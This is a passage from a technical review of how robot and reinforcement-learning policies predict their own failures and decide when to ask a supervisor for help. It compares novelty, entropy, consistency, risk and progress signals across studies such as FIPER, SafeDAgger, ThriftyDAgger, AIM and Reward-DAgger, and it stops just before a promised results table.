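*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduced FIPER, which raises an alarm only in the fourth case. It works with diffusion and flow-matching policies that generate a *chunk* of 8 or 16 future actions, carry out the first few, then generate another chunk.

Its novelty score is random network distillation, applied to features from the policy's own image encoder. The researchers trained the predictor on successful runs of the policy, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one, so a state counts as novel if it is unlike the states in those runs. If the robot drops a block, the result may look novel even though nobody has changed the block or the table.

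The confidence score is the *action-chunk entropy*:

1. The policy generates between 30 and 256 chunks from the same observation, depending on the task.
2. For each future step, the algorithm takes the position of the robot's hand in every chunk and sorts these positions into cells of a fixed size.
3. It computes the entropy of the shares of positions in the cells.
4. It adds up the entropies over all the future steps.

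The researchers use entropy because variance is misleading when several actions are acceptable. Suppose the robot's hand has to pass an obstacle, and the cells are 10 cm wide:

| Sideways positions in the sampled chunks | Variance (cm²) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 cm to the right | 0 | 0 |
| Half 20 cm to the left, half 20 cm to the right | 400 | 1 bit |
| Spread evenly from 20 cm left to 20 cm right | 133 | 2 bits |

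In the second row, the policy has learned two good ways around the obstacle. In the third, it has no clear plan, and some of its paths hit the obstacle. Any variance threshold low enough to flag the third row also flags the second, while an entropy threshold of 1.5 bits flags only the third.

This entropy comes from repeated samples of a single policy, so it includes any variation the supervisor demonstrated. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that a lot of this variation in successful runs can raise the threshold and cause missed failures.

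FIPER adds up each score over a window of recent steps, so one odd image has little effect. It raises an alarm when both sums exceed their thresholds at the same moment.

### Five tasks, with and without changes

The researchers tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones. In simulation, a robot sorted two blocks into boxes, stacked blocks, or pushed a T-shaped object into position. The real robots folded a rope into a pretzel and pushed a chair under a table. To cause failures, they changed the sizes of objects, the target positions, the way the rope was twisted or the chair's starting position.

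In the simulated tasks, they also ran the policies under familiar conditions:

| Task | Success under familiar conditions | Success under changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 89% of 100 runs | 57% of 300 runs |
| Stacking | 60% of 200 runs | 36% of 600 runs |
| Pushing the T | 40% of 150 runs | 29% of 150 runs |

These figures show that novelty alone would predict failure poorly, even with a detector that flagged every run under changed conditions and no others. In sorting, that detector would catch 129 of the 140 failures but also flag 171 of the 260 successful runs. Its balanced accuracy would be about 63% in sorting and 59% and 56% in the other two tasks, compared with 50% for guessing.

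A good failure score should be higher when the policy fails under familiar conditions than when it succeeds under changed ones. On average, FIPER's novelty score and its action-based entropy score both met this standard. The gap was wider for the novelty score than for two other novelty measures, distance to cluster centres and the flow score from FAIL-Detect, and wider for the entropy score than for two other action-based scores. However, failing and successful runs generally differed less in the action-based scores than in the novelty scores.

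The novelty score's success here is consistent with the calculation above. Its predictor was trained only on successful runs, so a robot that starts to fail under familiar conditions soon reaches states absent from the training data. The score can then rise because of the failure itself as well as the changes the researchers made.

The next table shows how accurately each rule classifies individual runs, which the average scores leave out. It gives balanced accuracy for each task, then averages over the five tasks. Detection time is the time of the first alarm in a correctly flagged failure, as a fraction of the maximum run length.

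| | Novelty alone | Entropy alone | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 59% | 65% | 66% |
| Stacking | 70% | 73% | 73% |
| Pushing the T | 55% | 71% | 71% |
| Pretzel | 72% | 82% | 85% |
| Chair | 80% | 80% | 96% |
| **Average accuracy** | 67% | 74% | 78% |
| Failing runs flagged | 89% | 92% | 92% |
| Successful runs without an alarm | 45% | 56% | 65% |
| Detection time | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

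Entropy was at least as accurate as novelty in every task. Novelty gave earlier alarms, but it also raised alarms in more than half of the successful runs, and a rule that raises alarms so often will naturally raise them early.

Requiring both scores raised average accuracy by four points over entropy alone, but most of that gain came from the chair task, which had only 20 test runs. In the simulated tasks, which had 1,500 test runs, the gain was at most one point. The evidence for combining the scores is therefore weak, though the combination did no worse than either score alone in any task.

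The researchers also chose each method's window length and threshold type based on which did best on these same tasks, so all the accuracies are somewhat optimistic. They warn that even 78% may be too low for uses such as an assembly line, where robots must recognise failures reliably and false alarms are costly.

### Can a policy's entropy detect unseen states?

FIPER treats novelty and entropy as separate warnings, but an earlier study, *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* (Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues, 2020), used entropy to detect novelty. Its agents played CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They learned by *reinforcement learning*, from rewards instead of demonstrations, but their policies still give a probability to each action, so entropy is easy to compute.

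The researchers trained 40 agents on only four levels each and kept the eight that reached the maximum reward. They then checked whether each agent's entropy was higher in states from new levels than in states from its training levels. The table gives the median *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen new state gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

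| Score | Median AUC |
|---|---|
| Entropy of the policy after its first training update | 0.74 |
| Entropy of the fully trained policy | 0.63 |
| Autoencoder's reconstruction error | 0.65 |
| Two detectors trained on artificial outliers | 0.65 and 0.69 |

A model's own output can therefore detect unseen states, but the best detector was an agent that had barely begun to learn the game, so its entropy can't have been a good guide to which action was right. Sedlmeier's team suggest that the network first learns general image features and later relies mainly on those that matter for reward.

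A robot would have to use the fully trained policy, which had the lowest median and ranged from 0.52 to 0.76. The study measured only whether a level was new, so this doesn't show that the policy's entropy is a bad guide to failure. If the agent could handle a new level, low entropy there was appropriate.

### Agents that ask a mentor in CoinRun

An agent can also be confident and wrong in CoinRun. When the coin is always at the far right during training, an agent can get full reward by learning to run right. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that such an agent typically ignores a coin in the middle of the level and runs to the end. But an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level also found coins elsewhere.

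Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether asking for help would solve this problem. They trained an agent with the coin at the far right and then moved the coin to random places. At any step, the agent could ask a mentor to choose the action. The mentor was a second agent, trained with the coin in random places.

Five of the rules used the agent's output. One triggered a request when the highest action probability was low, and another when the probability of the chosen action was low. Two others did the same with *logits*, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. The fifth triggered a request when entropy was high.

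Two other rules used Deep SVDD, a novelty detector that trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a single point. An input mapped far from this point counts as novel. One rule applied the detector to the game image, and the other to the features from the agent's second-to-last layer.

The researchers ran each rule at many thresholds on 1,000 levels and compared rewards at equal rates of asking. All the rules did better than never asking, and the five confidence rules did about equally well. Detecting novelty in the agent's features worked clearly better than using confidence, while detecting it in the raw image worked only slightly better.

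Asking at random, with a fixed probability at each step, beat all the confidence rules and roughly matched the novelty rules. The confidence rules mostly made the agent ask at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so some are likely to come earlier. If passing the coin takes 20 steps and the agent has a 10% chance of asking at each step, it has an 88% chance of asking at least once during those steps.

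Trinh's team trained two more rules on the test levels to see how much better a rule could do. A real designer couldn't train on those levels. Both rules did far better than random requests. The rule given the game image triggered requests in 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was absent. The rule given the agent's features triggered requests less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it wasn't (13.4%). It had learned to trigger them near ledges, where the coin often was.

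Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin, which it never had to recognise during training, so neither confidence nor feature novelty can respond to a coin in the wrong place. The coin does appear in the raw image, but it covers only a few pixels, which a novelty detector can easily miss.

The agent in this study was confident in novel situations, so one would expect novelty to work better than confidence as a signal for requesting help, and it did. However, the researchers found no connection between the coin's appearance and when feature novelty triggered a request. Feature novelty's advantage seems to have come from triggering requests throughout the level, as the random rule did.

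### Nineteen environments and no overall winner

One game isn't enough to show which kind of rule is better. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a larger comparison, YRC-Bench (short for Yield and Request Control), with three grid worlds, eleven video games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. The learners in the grid worlds and video games used reinforcement learning, while those in the arm tasks had trained on 100 demonstrations. Compared with training, the tests had larger grids, harder levels, or objects with new shapes and colours.

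At each step, a rule gave control to either the learner or a simulated supervisor. The confidence rules used the highest logit, the highest probability, the gap between the two highest probabilities, the entropy, or a score called energy that combines all the logits. The novelty rules used Deep SVDD on the observation, the learner's features, its action probabilities, or combinations of these.

Each query to the supervisor subtracts a penalty from the learner's reward. At the highest penalty, a learner that always leaves control to the supervisor ends up with about zero net reward. The researchers tested each rule at several penalties and combined the results into one score.

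They also had to choose thresholds without access to the test conditions or the real supervisor, so they simulated the situation on the training tasks, using a deliberately undertrained learner as the learner and the normal learner as the supervisor. Choosing thresholds under the true test conditions made little difference in most environments, so poor thresholds weren't the main problem.

No rule was best in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking at random again did surprisingly well, beating more sophisticated rules in several environments. The confidence rules did significantly better than the Deep SVDD novelty rules in 10 environments, mainly video games and arm tasks. In the other nine, the difference may have been small, so the novelty rules were not necessarily better there.

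In three environments, some of these rules came close to the best performance the researchers could find. The rule based on the highest logit did so in a grid world where the agent must find a key and unlock a door. In a grid world with lethal lava, a novelty rule and the rule based on the gap between probabilities both came close. Confidence rules came close in a climbing game.

The arm tasks are the most relevant to imitation learning. In these tasks, all the ordinary rules did much worse than rules the researchers trained by reinforcement learning with access to the test conditions and the supervisor. In the task of packing pairs of objects, the worst of these privileged rules scored 0.83 and the best ordinary rule scored 0.73. In the other four arm tasks, the privileged rules did at least 21% to 40% better, depending on the task.

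In 15 of the 19 environments, privileged rules given the raw observations beat those given only the learner's features or outputs. This fits the CoinRun finding that a learner's own network may lack the information to decide when it needs help.

The two studies disagree about which kind of rule is better, but they tested the rules differently. In the CoinRun study, the level's contents changed, and the researchers compared rules at equal rates of asking. In the benchmark, many changes made the task harder, and each rule used a threshold chosen beforehand. Danesh and colleagues suggest that confidence may be enough when a change mainly affects how the agent behaves rather than how the scene looks.

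Their result is also weaker evidence against novelty than the count suggests. They tested only one novelty method, with its default settings, and they describe its rule inconsistently. In the main text, the learner asks when a state is far from the familiar ones, but in the appendix it asks when the anomaly score is *below* the threshold. This is probably a writing error, but if the code did the same, the novelty rule would have asked in the most familiar states.

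### Comparisons on vision-language-action models

More recent studies have tried both kinds of measure on large robot policies. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* tested π0.5 on simulated tasks with objects moved from their usual places. It compared two novelty scores with three scores based on the model's actions. One of those three measures how much the model's actions differ from those of four copies with slightly altered weights.

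The table gives the AUC for three groups of 500 runs, one each from tasks that emphasise spatial relations, different objects, and different goals. The AUC here is the chance that a failing run gets a higher score than a successful one.

| Score | Spatial relations | Objects | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty: distance to cluster centres | 0.782 | 0.369 | 0.648 |
| Novelty: random network distillation | 0.815 | 0.604 | 0.859 |
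| Entropy of sampled actions | 0.837 | 0.428 | 0.885 |
| Variance of sampled actions | 0.943 | 0.484 | 0.848 |
| Disagreement among altered copies | 0.961 | 0.640 | 0.891 |

Entropy predicted failure slightly better than random network distillation in two groups and much worse in the object tasks. An AUC below 0.5 means that failed runs tended to have lower scores than successful ones. In the object tasks, the policy failed in 79% of runs, and its sampled actions tended to have lower entropy in failed runs than in successful ones. A robot that confidently reaches for where an object used to be would produce this pattern. Earlier work cited in the paper found that such models sometimes ignore the instruction and repeat memorised movements.

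Variance also beat entropy in two of the three groups, although the obstacle example suggests the opposite. One possible reason is that these tasks had fewer equally good ways to act. Another is that both scores used only five sampled chunks, which may be too few to estimate entropy well. FIPER used at least 30.

Large models are slow, so the number of samples matters. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) found that their version of FIPER's entropy score, which requires 32 samples at each step, was too slow for real-time control. They replaced it with *action chunk consistency*, which uses only the actions the policy has already generated. If the policy plans 16 moves and carries out 8 before planning again, the second half of the old plan covers the same period as the first half of the new one. The score is the average difference between these two halves, divided by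 how far the hand moves in that period. A 2 cm difference therefore counts ten times as much in a 4 cm movement as in a 40 cm movement.

A policy can change its plan once and still succeed, so the score is a running average that rises only if the plans keep changing. The score won't detect a policy that sticks to a bad plan.

The novelty score measures how far the features in the policy's last layer are from the training average. A deviation counts for more in directions where the training features varied little. The alarm goes off if either score exceeds its threshold.

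The experiments tested two models, π0.5 and the smaller X-VLA, on real robots with about 80 runs per task. The scores in the table summarise the trade-off between catching failures and avoiding false alarms across all thresholds. A perfect score is 1.

| Task and model | Novelty | Consistency | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, X-VLA | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Blocks, π0.5 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
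| Drawer, X-VLA | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Cups, X-VLA | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Cups, π0.5 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Consistency predicted failure better than novelty for both models in the block task, which required precision, and in the cup task, where the demonstrations showed several ways to act. Novelty was better for both models in the drawer task, which had many stages. Accepting a warning from either score did better than both individual scores in only two of these six cases, but it was never the worst option. That is useful if the designer doesn't know in advance which kind of failure a task will produce.

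### Require both scores, or accept either?

FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores are high, while VLA-FAIL raises one when either is high. Compared with using one score at the same threshold, requiring both can only reduce the number of false alarms and detected failures, while accepting either can only increase them. The size of these effects depends on how often the two scores flag the same runs.

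Suppose a robot makes 1,000 runs, of which 100 fail. A novelty score flags 80% of the failing runs and 20% of the successful ones. A confidence score flags 70% and 10%. Both scores flag 65 of the failing runs and 60 of the successful ones, which determines the rest:

| Case | Failing runs | Successful runs | Share that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel and unsure | 65 | 60 | 52% |
| Novel and sure | 15 | 120 | 11% |
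| Familiar and unsure | 5 | 30 | 14% |
| Familiar and sure | 15 | 690 | 2% |

When the scores disagree in this example, failure is unlikely whichever one is high, but still at least five times as likely as when both are low. The next table compares this overlap with the overlap expected if the scores were independent within failing runs and within successful runs.

| Rule | Failures caught | False alarms | Failures caught if independent | False alarms if independent |
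|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require both | 65 | 60 | 56 | 18 |
| Confidence alone | 70 | 90 | 70 | 90 |
| Novelty alone | 80 | 180 | 80 | 180 |
| Accept either | 85 | 210 | 94 | 252 |

If the scores are independent, requiring both to flag a run leaves only 18 false alarms, and accepting a flag from either misses only 6 failures. Overlap between the scores weakens both effects, and if they always flagged the same runs, combining them would change nothing. Scores that a robot computes from the same network are likely to overlap a good deal, since they can share its blind spots.

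The best rule also depends on how bad a missed failure is compared with a needless query. With the overlap, querying when either score signals failure catches 15 more failures than using confidence alone but adds 120 needless queries, or 8 per extra failure caught. Querying only when both signal failure saves 30 needless queries compared with confidence alone but misses 5 more failures, or 6 queries saved per extra failure missed. The robot should therefore query on either score if a missed failure is as bad as 20 needless queries, and require both if it is only as bad as 3.

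These comparisons hold the thresholds fixed, but a designer can change them along with the rule. FIPER's researchers tried both rules with a strict threshold, constant throughout the run, and a more sensitive one that varied with time:

| Threshold | Rule | Failing runs flagged | Successful runs without an alarm | Balanced accuracy | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Require both | 59% | 87% | 73% | 0.45 |
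| Strict | Accept either | 93% | 43% | 68% | 0.20 |
| Sensitive | Require both | 91% | 65% | 78% | 0.30 |
| Sensitive | Accept either | 100% | 5% | 53% | 0.02 |

Raising an alarm only when both scores indicated a failure worked best with sensitive thresholds, because each score could prevent many of the other's false alarms. Raising an alarm when either score did so needed strict thresholds, but still gave earlier warnings than requiring both. Römer and colleagues recommend the either-score rule as an alternative where a failure could injure people or damage something expensive.

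Conformal calibration can also guarantee a lower false-alarm rate when both scores must raise an alarm than when either one is enough. If each score raises a false alarm in at most 5% of successful runs under familiar conditions, requiring both keeps the rate at or below 5%, while accepting either could raise it to 10%. The sensitive threshold that gave FIPER its best accuracy has no such guarantee.

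The main risk of requiring both novelty and low confidence is that a confident policy can prevent the alarm, and no choice of thresholds removes this risk. In the CoinRun study, the agent was confident as it ran past the coin, so this rule would have kept it from asking when it needed help. FIPER's approach of requiring both suits tasks like the five it was tested on, where most failures involved both novel observations and uncertain actions.

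A robot can also respond to the four cases in more than two ways. *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) describes a method that distinguishes visual novelty, ambiguous instructions and mismatches between the instruction and the scene. If a situation is only partly novel, the robot reasons about it further instead of refusing to act. With a blue mug, the robot might then do some extra computation instead of querying the supervisor.

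## How can a robot catch failures in familiar states?

A novelty measure depends only on where the training data lie, so it doesn't detect a policy's errors in states that the supervisor demonstrated many times. Such errors have several causes, and more demonstrations don't always remove them.

A robot can fail in a familiar state when the task allows very little error. Suppose a robot arm carries a peg through open air and then pushes it into a hole with 1 mm of clearance on each side. Every demonstration includes both parts, so both are equally familiar. If the policy's sideways error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 mm, the error does no harm in the air, but the peg misses the hole about 32% of the time. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) object to relying on novelty alone because it doesn't measure how precise an action has to be. Their examples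 include moving a fork close to a person's mouth and placing an object on a crowded shelf.

A policy can also be too simple for the data, like the linear policy that can't follow a sharp bend, or it can average inconsistent labels and drive straight at an obstacle.

Finally, the policy may lack information that the supervisor has. In Zhang and Cho's *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Simulated Driving*, the supervisor was a program with access to the positions of other cars, while the policy received only a camera image. A car hidden behind a truck could change the supervisor's action without changing the image.

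SHIV responds to some of these errors through its region of mishandled states. Other methods train a separate model to predict how far the policy's action will be from the supervisor's, or whether the robot will finish its task.

### SafeDAgger predicts the policy's error

In SafeDAgger, Zhang and Cho train a *safety classifier* alongside the policy. A state counts as safe under the discrepancy rule if the squared difference between the policy's steering and the supervisor's is at most τ. They set τ to 0.0025, so a state was unsafe if the two differed by more than 0.05 on a steering scale from −1 to 1. About 22% of the initial training examples were unsafe. The classifier learns from states where the supervisor's action is known, then predicts whether new states are safe without querying the supervisor.

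The algorithm works as follows:

1. The supervisor drives, and the algorithm trains the policy on the recorded images. It trains the classifier on these images plus a second set that the policy hasn't trained on.
2. The policy drives, and the supervisor takes over whenever the classifier predicts an unsafe state.
3. The algorithm adds only the flagged states to the training data, retrains both models and returns to step 2.

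The second set of images matters because a flexible policy can match its own training labels almost exactly. A classifier trained only on the policy's training images would have hardly any errors to learn from.

Zhang and Cho tested SafeDAgger in a racing simulator, with seven tracks for training and three for testing. Even before the first DAgger round, the car drove perfectly when the classifier could hand control to the supervisor. The supervisor drove 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic. After three rounds, the policy drove perfectly by itself.

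Ordinary DAgger improved more slowly, although Zhang and Cho gave it as many training images as SafeDAgger. DAgger collected up to 390,000 labelled images per round, and they picked 30,000 or 10,000 of these at random. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the classifier's choice of images, because SafeDAgger's supervisor also took over in unsafe states, which changed where the car went.

### Does the classifier need a classifier?

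The safety classifier is a learned model, so covariate shift can cause errors in it too. In the earlier example with two tight clusters, the policy is right on every demonstration, including any that the designer holds out. A classifier trained on those demonstrations would learn only from safe examples, so it would probably rate the state at (4, 3) as safe even though the policy steers the wrong way there.

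Zhang and Cho give two reasons why the classifier should handle unseen states better than the policy does. One is that the classifier has its own training set. But the supervisor also drove while recording that set, so it contains no more drifts and recoveries than the policy's training data.

They also argue, more convincingly, that the classifier has an easier problem because it only has to separate safe states from unsafe ones. It might learn that the policy does well on empty roads and badly on crowded ones, and that rule could hold on a road it has never seen. However, the classifier takes its input from one of the policy's layers, so it can't respond to anything that layer leaves out.

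As with a confidence rule, retraining may not correct the classifier's misses, because only flagged states get labels.

Even a perfect classifier would be predicting the wrong thing in some states. Menda and colleagues point out that a single limit on the difference between the robot's action and the supervisor's is too strict far from danger and too lax near it. With a limit of 2 mm, the robot with the peg would ask for help over a harmless 3 mm error in open air but carry on despite a 1.5 mm error at the hole.

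### Learning from the robot's own failures

SafeDAgger needs the supervisor's action for every state in the classifier's training data. *Fighting Failures with FIRE* (Ablett, Marić and Kelly, 2020) avoids this by training a model to tell the supervisor's behaviour from the robot's. The model scores each pair of state and action, and a score below 0.5 means the pair looks more like the robot's data. The robot stops and asks for help after β low scores in a row.

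The human's responses adjust β, which starts at 20. It rises by 1 after a false alarm and falls by 3 if the human has to stop the robot without having been warned. A lower β makes the system more cautious, and the larger step means that it adjusts more after a missed failure than after a false alarm.

Ablett and colleagues compared this score with the variance of a ten-member ensemble in three simulated manipulation tasks, using 200 runs at each of three stages of training. Each method predicted failure better in some cases, and asking the supervisor for help when either method raised an alarm gave reasonable results in all cases.

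The warning comes late because the robot must get several low scores in a row before it asks for help. From the average scores of successful and failed runs, Ablett and colleagues estimated that β should be at least 30, 35 and 50 steps in the three tasks. At ten steps a second, the robot would score low for 3 to 5 seconds before asking, in runs that last at most 7 or 8 seconds.

### ThriftyDAgger estimates the chance of success

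A large difference from the supervisor's action may be harmless, and a small one may ruin the task. ThriftyDAgger therefore estimates whether the robot will reach its goal:

Q(s, a) = E[Σ γ^(t′−t) · 1_G(s_t′)]

The sum covers the current step t and all later steps t′. The term 1_G(s) is 1 if s is a goal state and 0 otherwise. A run ends when it reaches the goal, so at most one term in the sum is non-zero. The discount γ makes distant success count slightly less than immediate success, but Hoque and colleagues set it to 0.9999, so Q is close to the probability of success. A network learns an estimate Q̂, and the risk is

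Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q̂(s, a)

For example, if the robot is 100 steps from the goal and has a 68% chance of reaching it, Q is about 0.67 and the risk is about 0.33.

The network can learn before a run ends. Its target for a state is 1 if the state is a goal, and otherwise the discount factor γ times its own estimate for the next state and the policy's action there. If the peg often jams at the hole, the estimate falls there first and then in the states that lead to the hole. The training data include the robot's own runs, which contain failures that successful demonstrations lack.

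By this calculation, if every run has to pass through the hole, the risk is already about 32% while the peg is in open air, and getting closer to the hole doesn't raise it. The risk rises when the peg is badly lined up and falls when it is well lined up, so it identifies runs that are going wrong rather than difficult places.

### When does a takeover start and end?

ThriftyDAgger also uses the variance across five policies as its novelty score. The supervisor takes over if either novelty or risk is too high. Hoque and colleagues trust the learned risk estimate only near the states it was trained on, so they rely on the novelty score in other states.

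The robot gets control back only if its action is close to the supervisor's and its risk is low. The risk threshold for ending a takeover is stricter than the one for starting it, so that control doesn't switch back and forth.

The designer chooses one number, α, which is the desired share of steps with a request. The algorithm calculates the thresholds from it and from the data:

| Decision | Quantity | Threshold |
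|---|---|---|
| Start a takeover | Novelty | The level exceeded in a share α of the states the policy has visited |
| Start a takeover | Risk | The level exceeded in a share α of the states the policy has visited |
| End a takeover | Difference between the two actions | The average difference in states the supervisor has visited |
| End a takeover | Risk | The median risk in states the policy has visited |

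With α = 0.01 and 10,000 visited states, novelty and risk would each exceed their thresholds in 100 states. Either one is enough to trigger a request, so the robot could ask for help in up to 200 states. In the main experiment, novelty triggered requests in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%, for a total of nearly twice α.

A fixed rate makes the supervisor's workload predictable, but it doesn't keep the risk of failure below a set level. The threshold marks the riskiest 1% of states whether the policy fails in half its runs or almost never.

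### Rings, cables and three robots at once

In the main simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. Each method except behavioural cloning started with 30 demonstrations and trained for 10,000 further steps. Behavioural cloning had 45 demonstrations and no takeovers. The last two columns cover training and exclude the initial demonstrations.

| Method | Success alone | Success with help | Takeovers | Supervisor actions |
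|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 24 of 100 | – | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 | 334 | 1,540 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 | 82 | 996 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 124 | 1,705 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 84 | 4,153 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 60 | 2,555 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 87 | 936 |

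ThriftyDAgger trained the best policy, but it took more than twice as many supervisor actions as HG-DAgger, where the human decides when to step in. It suits a supervisor who finds interruptions disruptive but doesn't mind staying at the controls.

A surgical robot had to lay a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs, using camera images of 64 by 64 pixels. Behavioural cloning failed in all 15 runs. Without help, HG-DAgger's policy succeeded in 10 of 15 runs and ThriftyDAgger's in 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both succeeded in all 15 when the supervisor could help.

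Hoque and colleagues also had ten people supervise three simulated robots at once. Participants played a memory game between requests when using the three methods in which the robot decides when to ask for help, but with HG-DAgger they watched the robots all the time.

| Method | Tasks completed | Takeovers | Supervisor actions | Pairs found in the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 5.1 | 10.6 | 198 | – |
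| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 22.1 | 234 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 10.0 | 220 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 7.9 | 179 | 33.0 |

Participants found SafeDAgger frustrating because it interrupted them so often, and felt that the robot kept asking for help in very similar situations. Some of the difference between SafeDAgger and ThriftyDAgger comes from their settings. SafeDAgger's threshold marked about 20% of states as unsafe, while ThriftyDAgger's target was 1%, so the study didn't compare the signals at equal rates of asking.

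### What do novelty and risk each add?

Removing either the novelty signal or the risk signal lowered the policy's success from 73% to 49%. Hoque and colleagues conclude that both are critical. In a second simulated task, stacking one block on another, success fell from 52% to 8% without novelty and to 31% without risk.

These results show that both parts helped, but they don't show that risk helped by catching failures in familiar states. In the ring task, removing risk barely changed the number of takeovers (from 84 to 87) but cut their average length from 49 supervisor actions to 11. The risk condition had evidently kept the supervisor in control for longer, so the policy trained on over four times as many corrections. Any rule that prolonged the takeovers might have produced some of the same improvement.

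The runs with help test each signal more directly as an alarm. Without help, the policies of both reduced versions succeeded 49% of the time, which would mean about 10 successes in 20 runs. With help, the robot succeeded in 18 runs when it asked based on novelty alone, but in only 12 when it asked based on risk alone. The risk signal triggered 12 takeovers and the novelty signal 30, so part of the gap may come from asking less often. Twenty runs is also a very small sample. But in this test, risk alone prevented few failures, and adding it to novelty brought at most two more successes.

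The experiment used ensemble variance as its novelty score, and this variance can also rise with uncertainty in familiar states. The results therefore can't show how much a risk estimate would add to a pure novelty measure, such as distance to the nearest demonstration.

### The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) returns to predicting where the policy will depart from the supervisor. In one example, a car ahead suddenly turns right and a human would intervene, but the ensemble's variance stays low. Later in training, the variance triggers a request on a curve that the policy can already handle.

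AIM learns a score Q(s, a) for how likely the supervisor would be to intervene if the robot took action a in state s. In states where the supervisor has acted, training pushes the score towards −1 for the supervisor's action. If the robot's action differs from the supervisor's by more than a limit ε, training also pushes the score for the robot's action towards +1. As the robot's policy improves, fewer of its actions get the +1 label.

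A second part of the training spreads the scores to states where the supervisor has never acted. It moves each state's score towards the discounted value of the highest score available in the next state. If an error is likely at the next junction, the score can rise on the road leading up to it. By contrast, SafeDAgger's standard classifier predicts only the error in the current state.

Cai and colleagues tested AIM in a driving simulator and in a grid world with doors between rooms. Trained programs acted as the supervisor and could give the robot-gated methods at most 2,000 actions during training.

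| Method | Driving: success | Grid world: success | Grid world: supervisor actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 33% | 1% | 2,000 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 60% | 38% | 2,000 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 58% | 42% | 2,000 |
| AIM | 82% | 63% | 400 |
| The supervisor itself | 84% | 78% | – |

Without the part that spreads scores between states, AIM's success rate in driving fell to 57%, about the same as the two ensemble methods. Most of its advantage therefore depended on using the differences it had found between the policy and the supervisor to score other states.

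In AIM, the robot asks for help when its score is in the top 5% of scores from its own stored states, and the algorithm keeps recalculating that threshold. If all the scores fall together, the threshold falls too. Falling scores therefore can't fully explain why AIM asks less often as the policy improves, although Cai and colleagues give that explanation. Takeovers can still become shorter, because each one ends once the robot's action is within ε of the supervisor's.

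The AIM experiments didn't include human supervisors, who make mistakes and take time to respond. AIM also labels any large departure from the supervisor's actions as an error, so a robot that passes an obstacle on a different side than the supervisor would gets a high score even if that route is equally good.

### Reward-DAgger watches for progress

The methods so far train a new model for each task and update it as the policy changes. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) instead uses a general-purpose *reward model*, a network trained on many robot tasks. The model takes a video of the robot and a written instruction, and estimates how much of the task is complete on a scale from 0 to 1. It doesn't need access to the policy.

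Progress may drop suddenly, as when an object slips from the gripper, or stall, as when the robot keeps missing a grasp. Reward-DAgger checks for drops in a short window of recent progress estimates and for stalls in a long one. For each window, it computes the *Spearman correlation* between progress and time. This is 1 if every estimate is higher than the one before, −1 if every estimate is lower, and around 0 if there is no trend.

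The short window triggers a request if the correlation is below −0.9 *and* progress has dropped by at least 0.05 from its highest value in the window. The long window triggers one if the correlation is below 0. Here is how the rules would treat four windows, shortened to five estimates each:

| Progress estimates | Correlation | Drop | Request if short window? | Request if long window? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
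| 0.50, 0.48, 0.46, 0.44, 0.42 | −1 | 0.08 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.500, 0.499, 0.498, 0.497, 0.496 | −1 | 0.004 | No | Yes |
| 0.44, 0.41, 0.43, 0.40, 0.42 | −0.5 | 0.02 | No | Yes |
| 0.40, 0.42, 0.41, 0.44, 0.43 | 0.8 | 0.01 | No | No |

The second row shows why the short window needs a minimum drop. The correlation depends only on the order of the estimates, so a tiny but steady decline gets the same value as a large one.

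Li and colleagues compared this rule with ThriftyDAgger, Diff-DAgger, the flow-based novelty score from FAIL-Detect and two other methods. Reward-DAgger had the highest balanced accuracy on all four simulated household tasks, with at least 96% on each. The flow score was competitive at some settings that gave early alarms.

The comparison favoured Reward-DAgger in one respect, because the researchers tried 3,600 combinations of its settings for each task but only 43 thresholds for each rival method. They chose Reward-DAgger's settings using runs labelled as successes or failures, then tested them on other runs.

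Settings chosen on a single task didn't transfer reliably to new tasks. Settings chosen jointly on three tasks did much better on a fourth. Their average accuracy matched that of settings tuned for that task, though alarms came about 7% later at equal accuracy. The researchers then chose one setting on four tasks and kept it fixed on two others, where its accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of what tuning achieved.

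They used the same setting on four real tasks, with π0.5 as the policy and a human as the supervisor. The table shows how often the policy succeeded without help in 20 runs per task, before and after two rounds of training.

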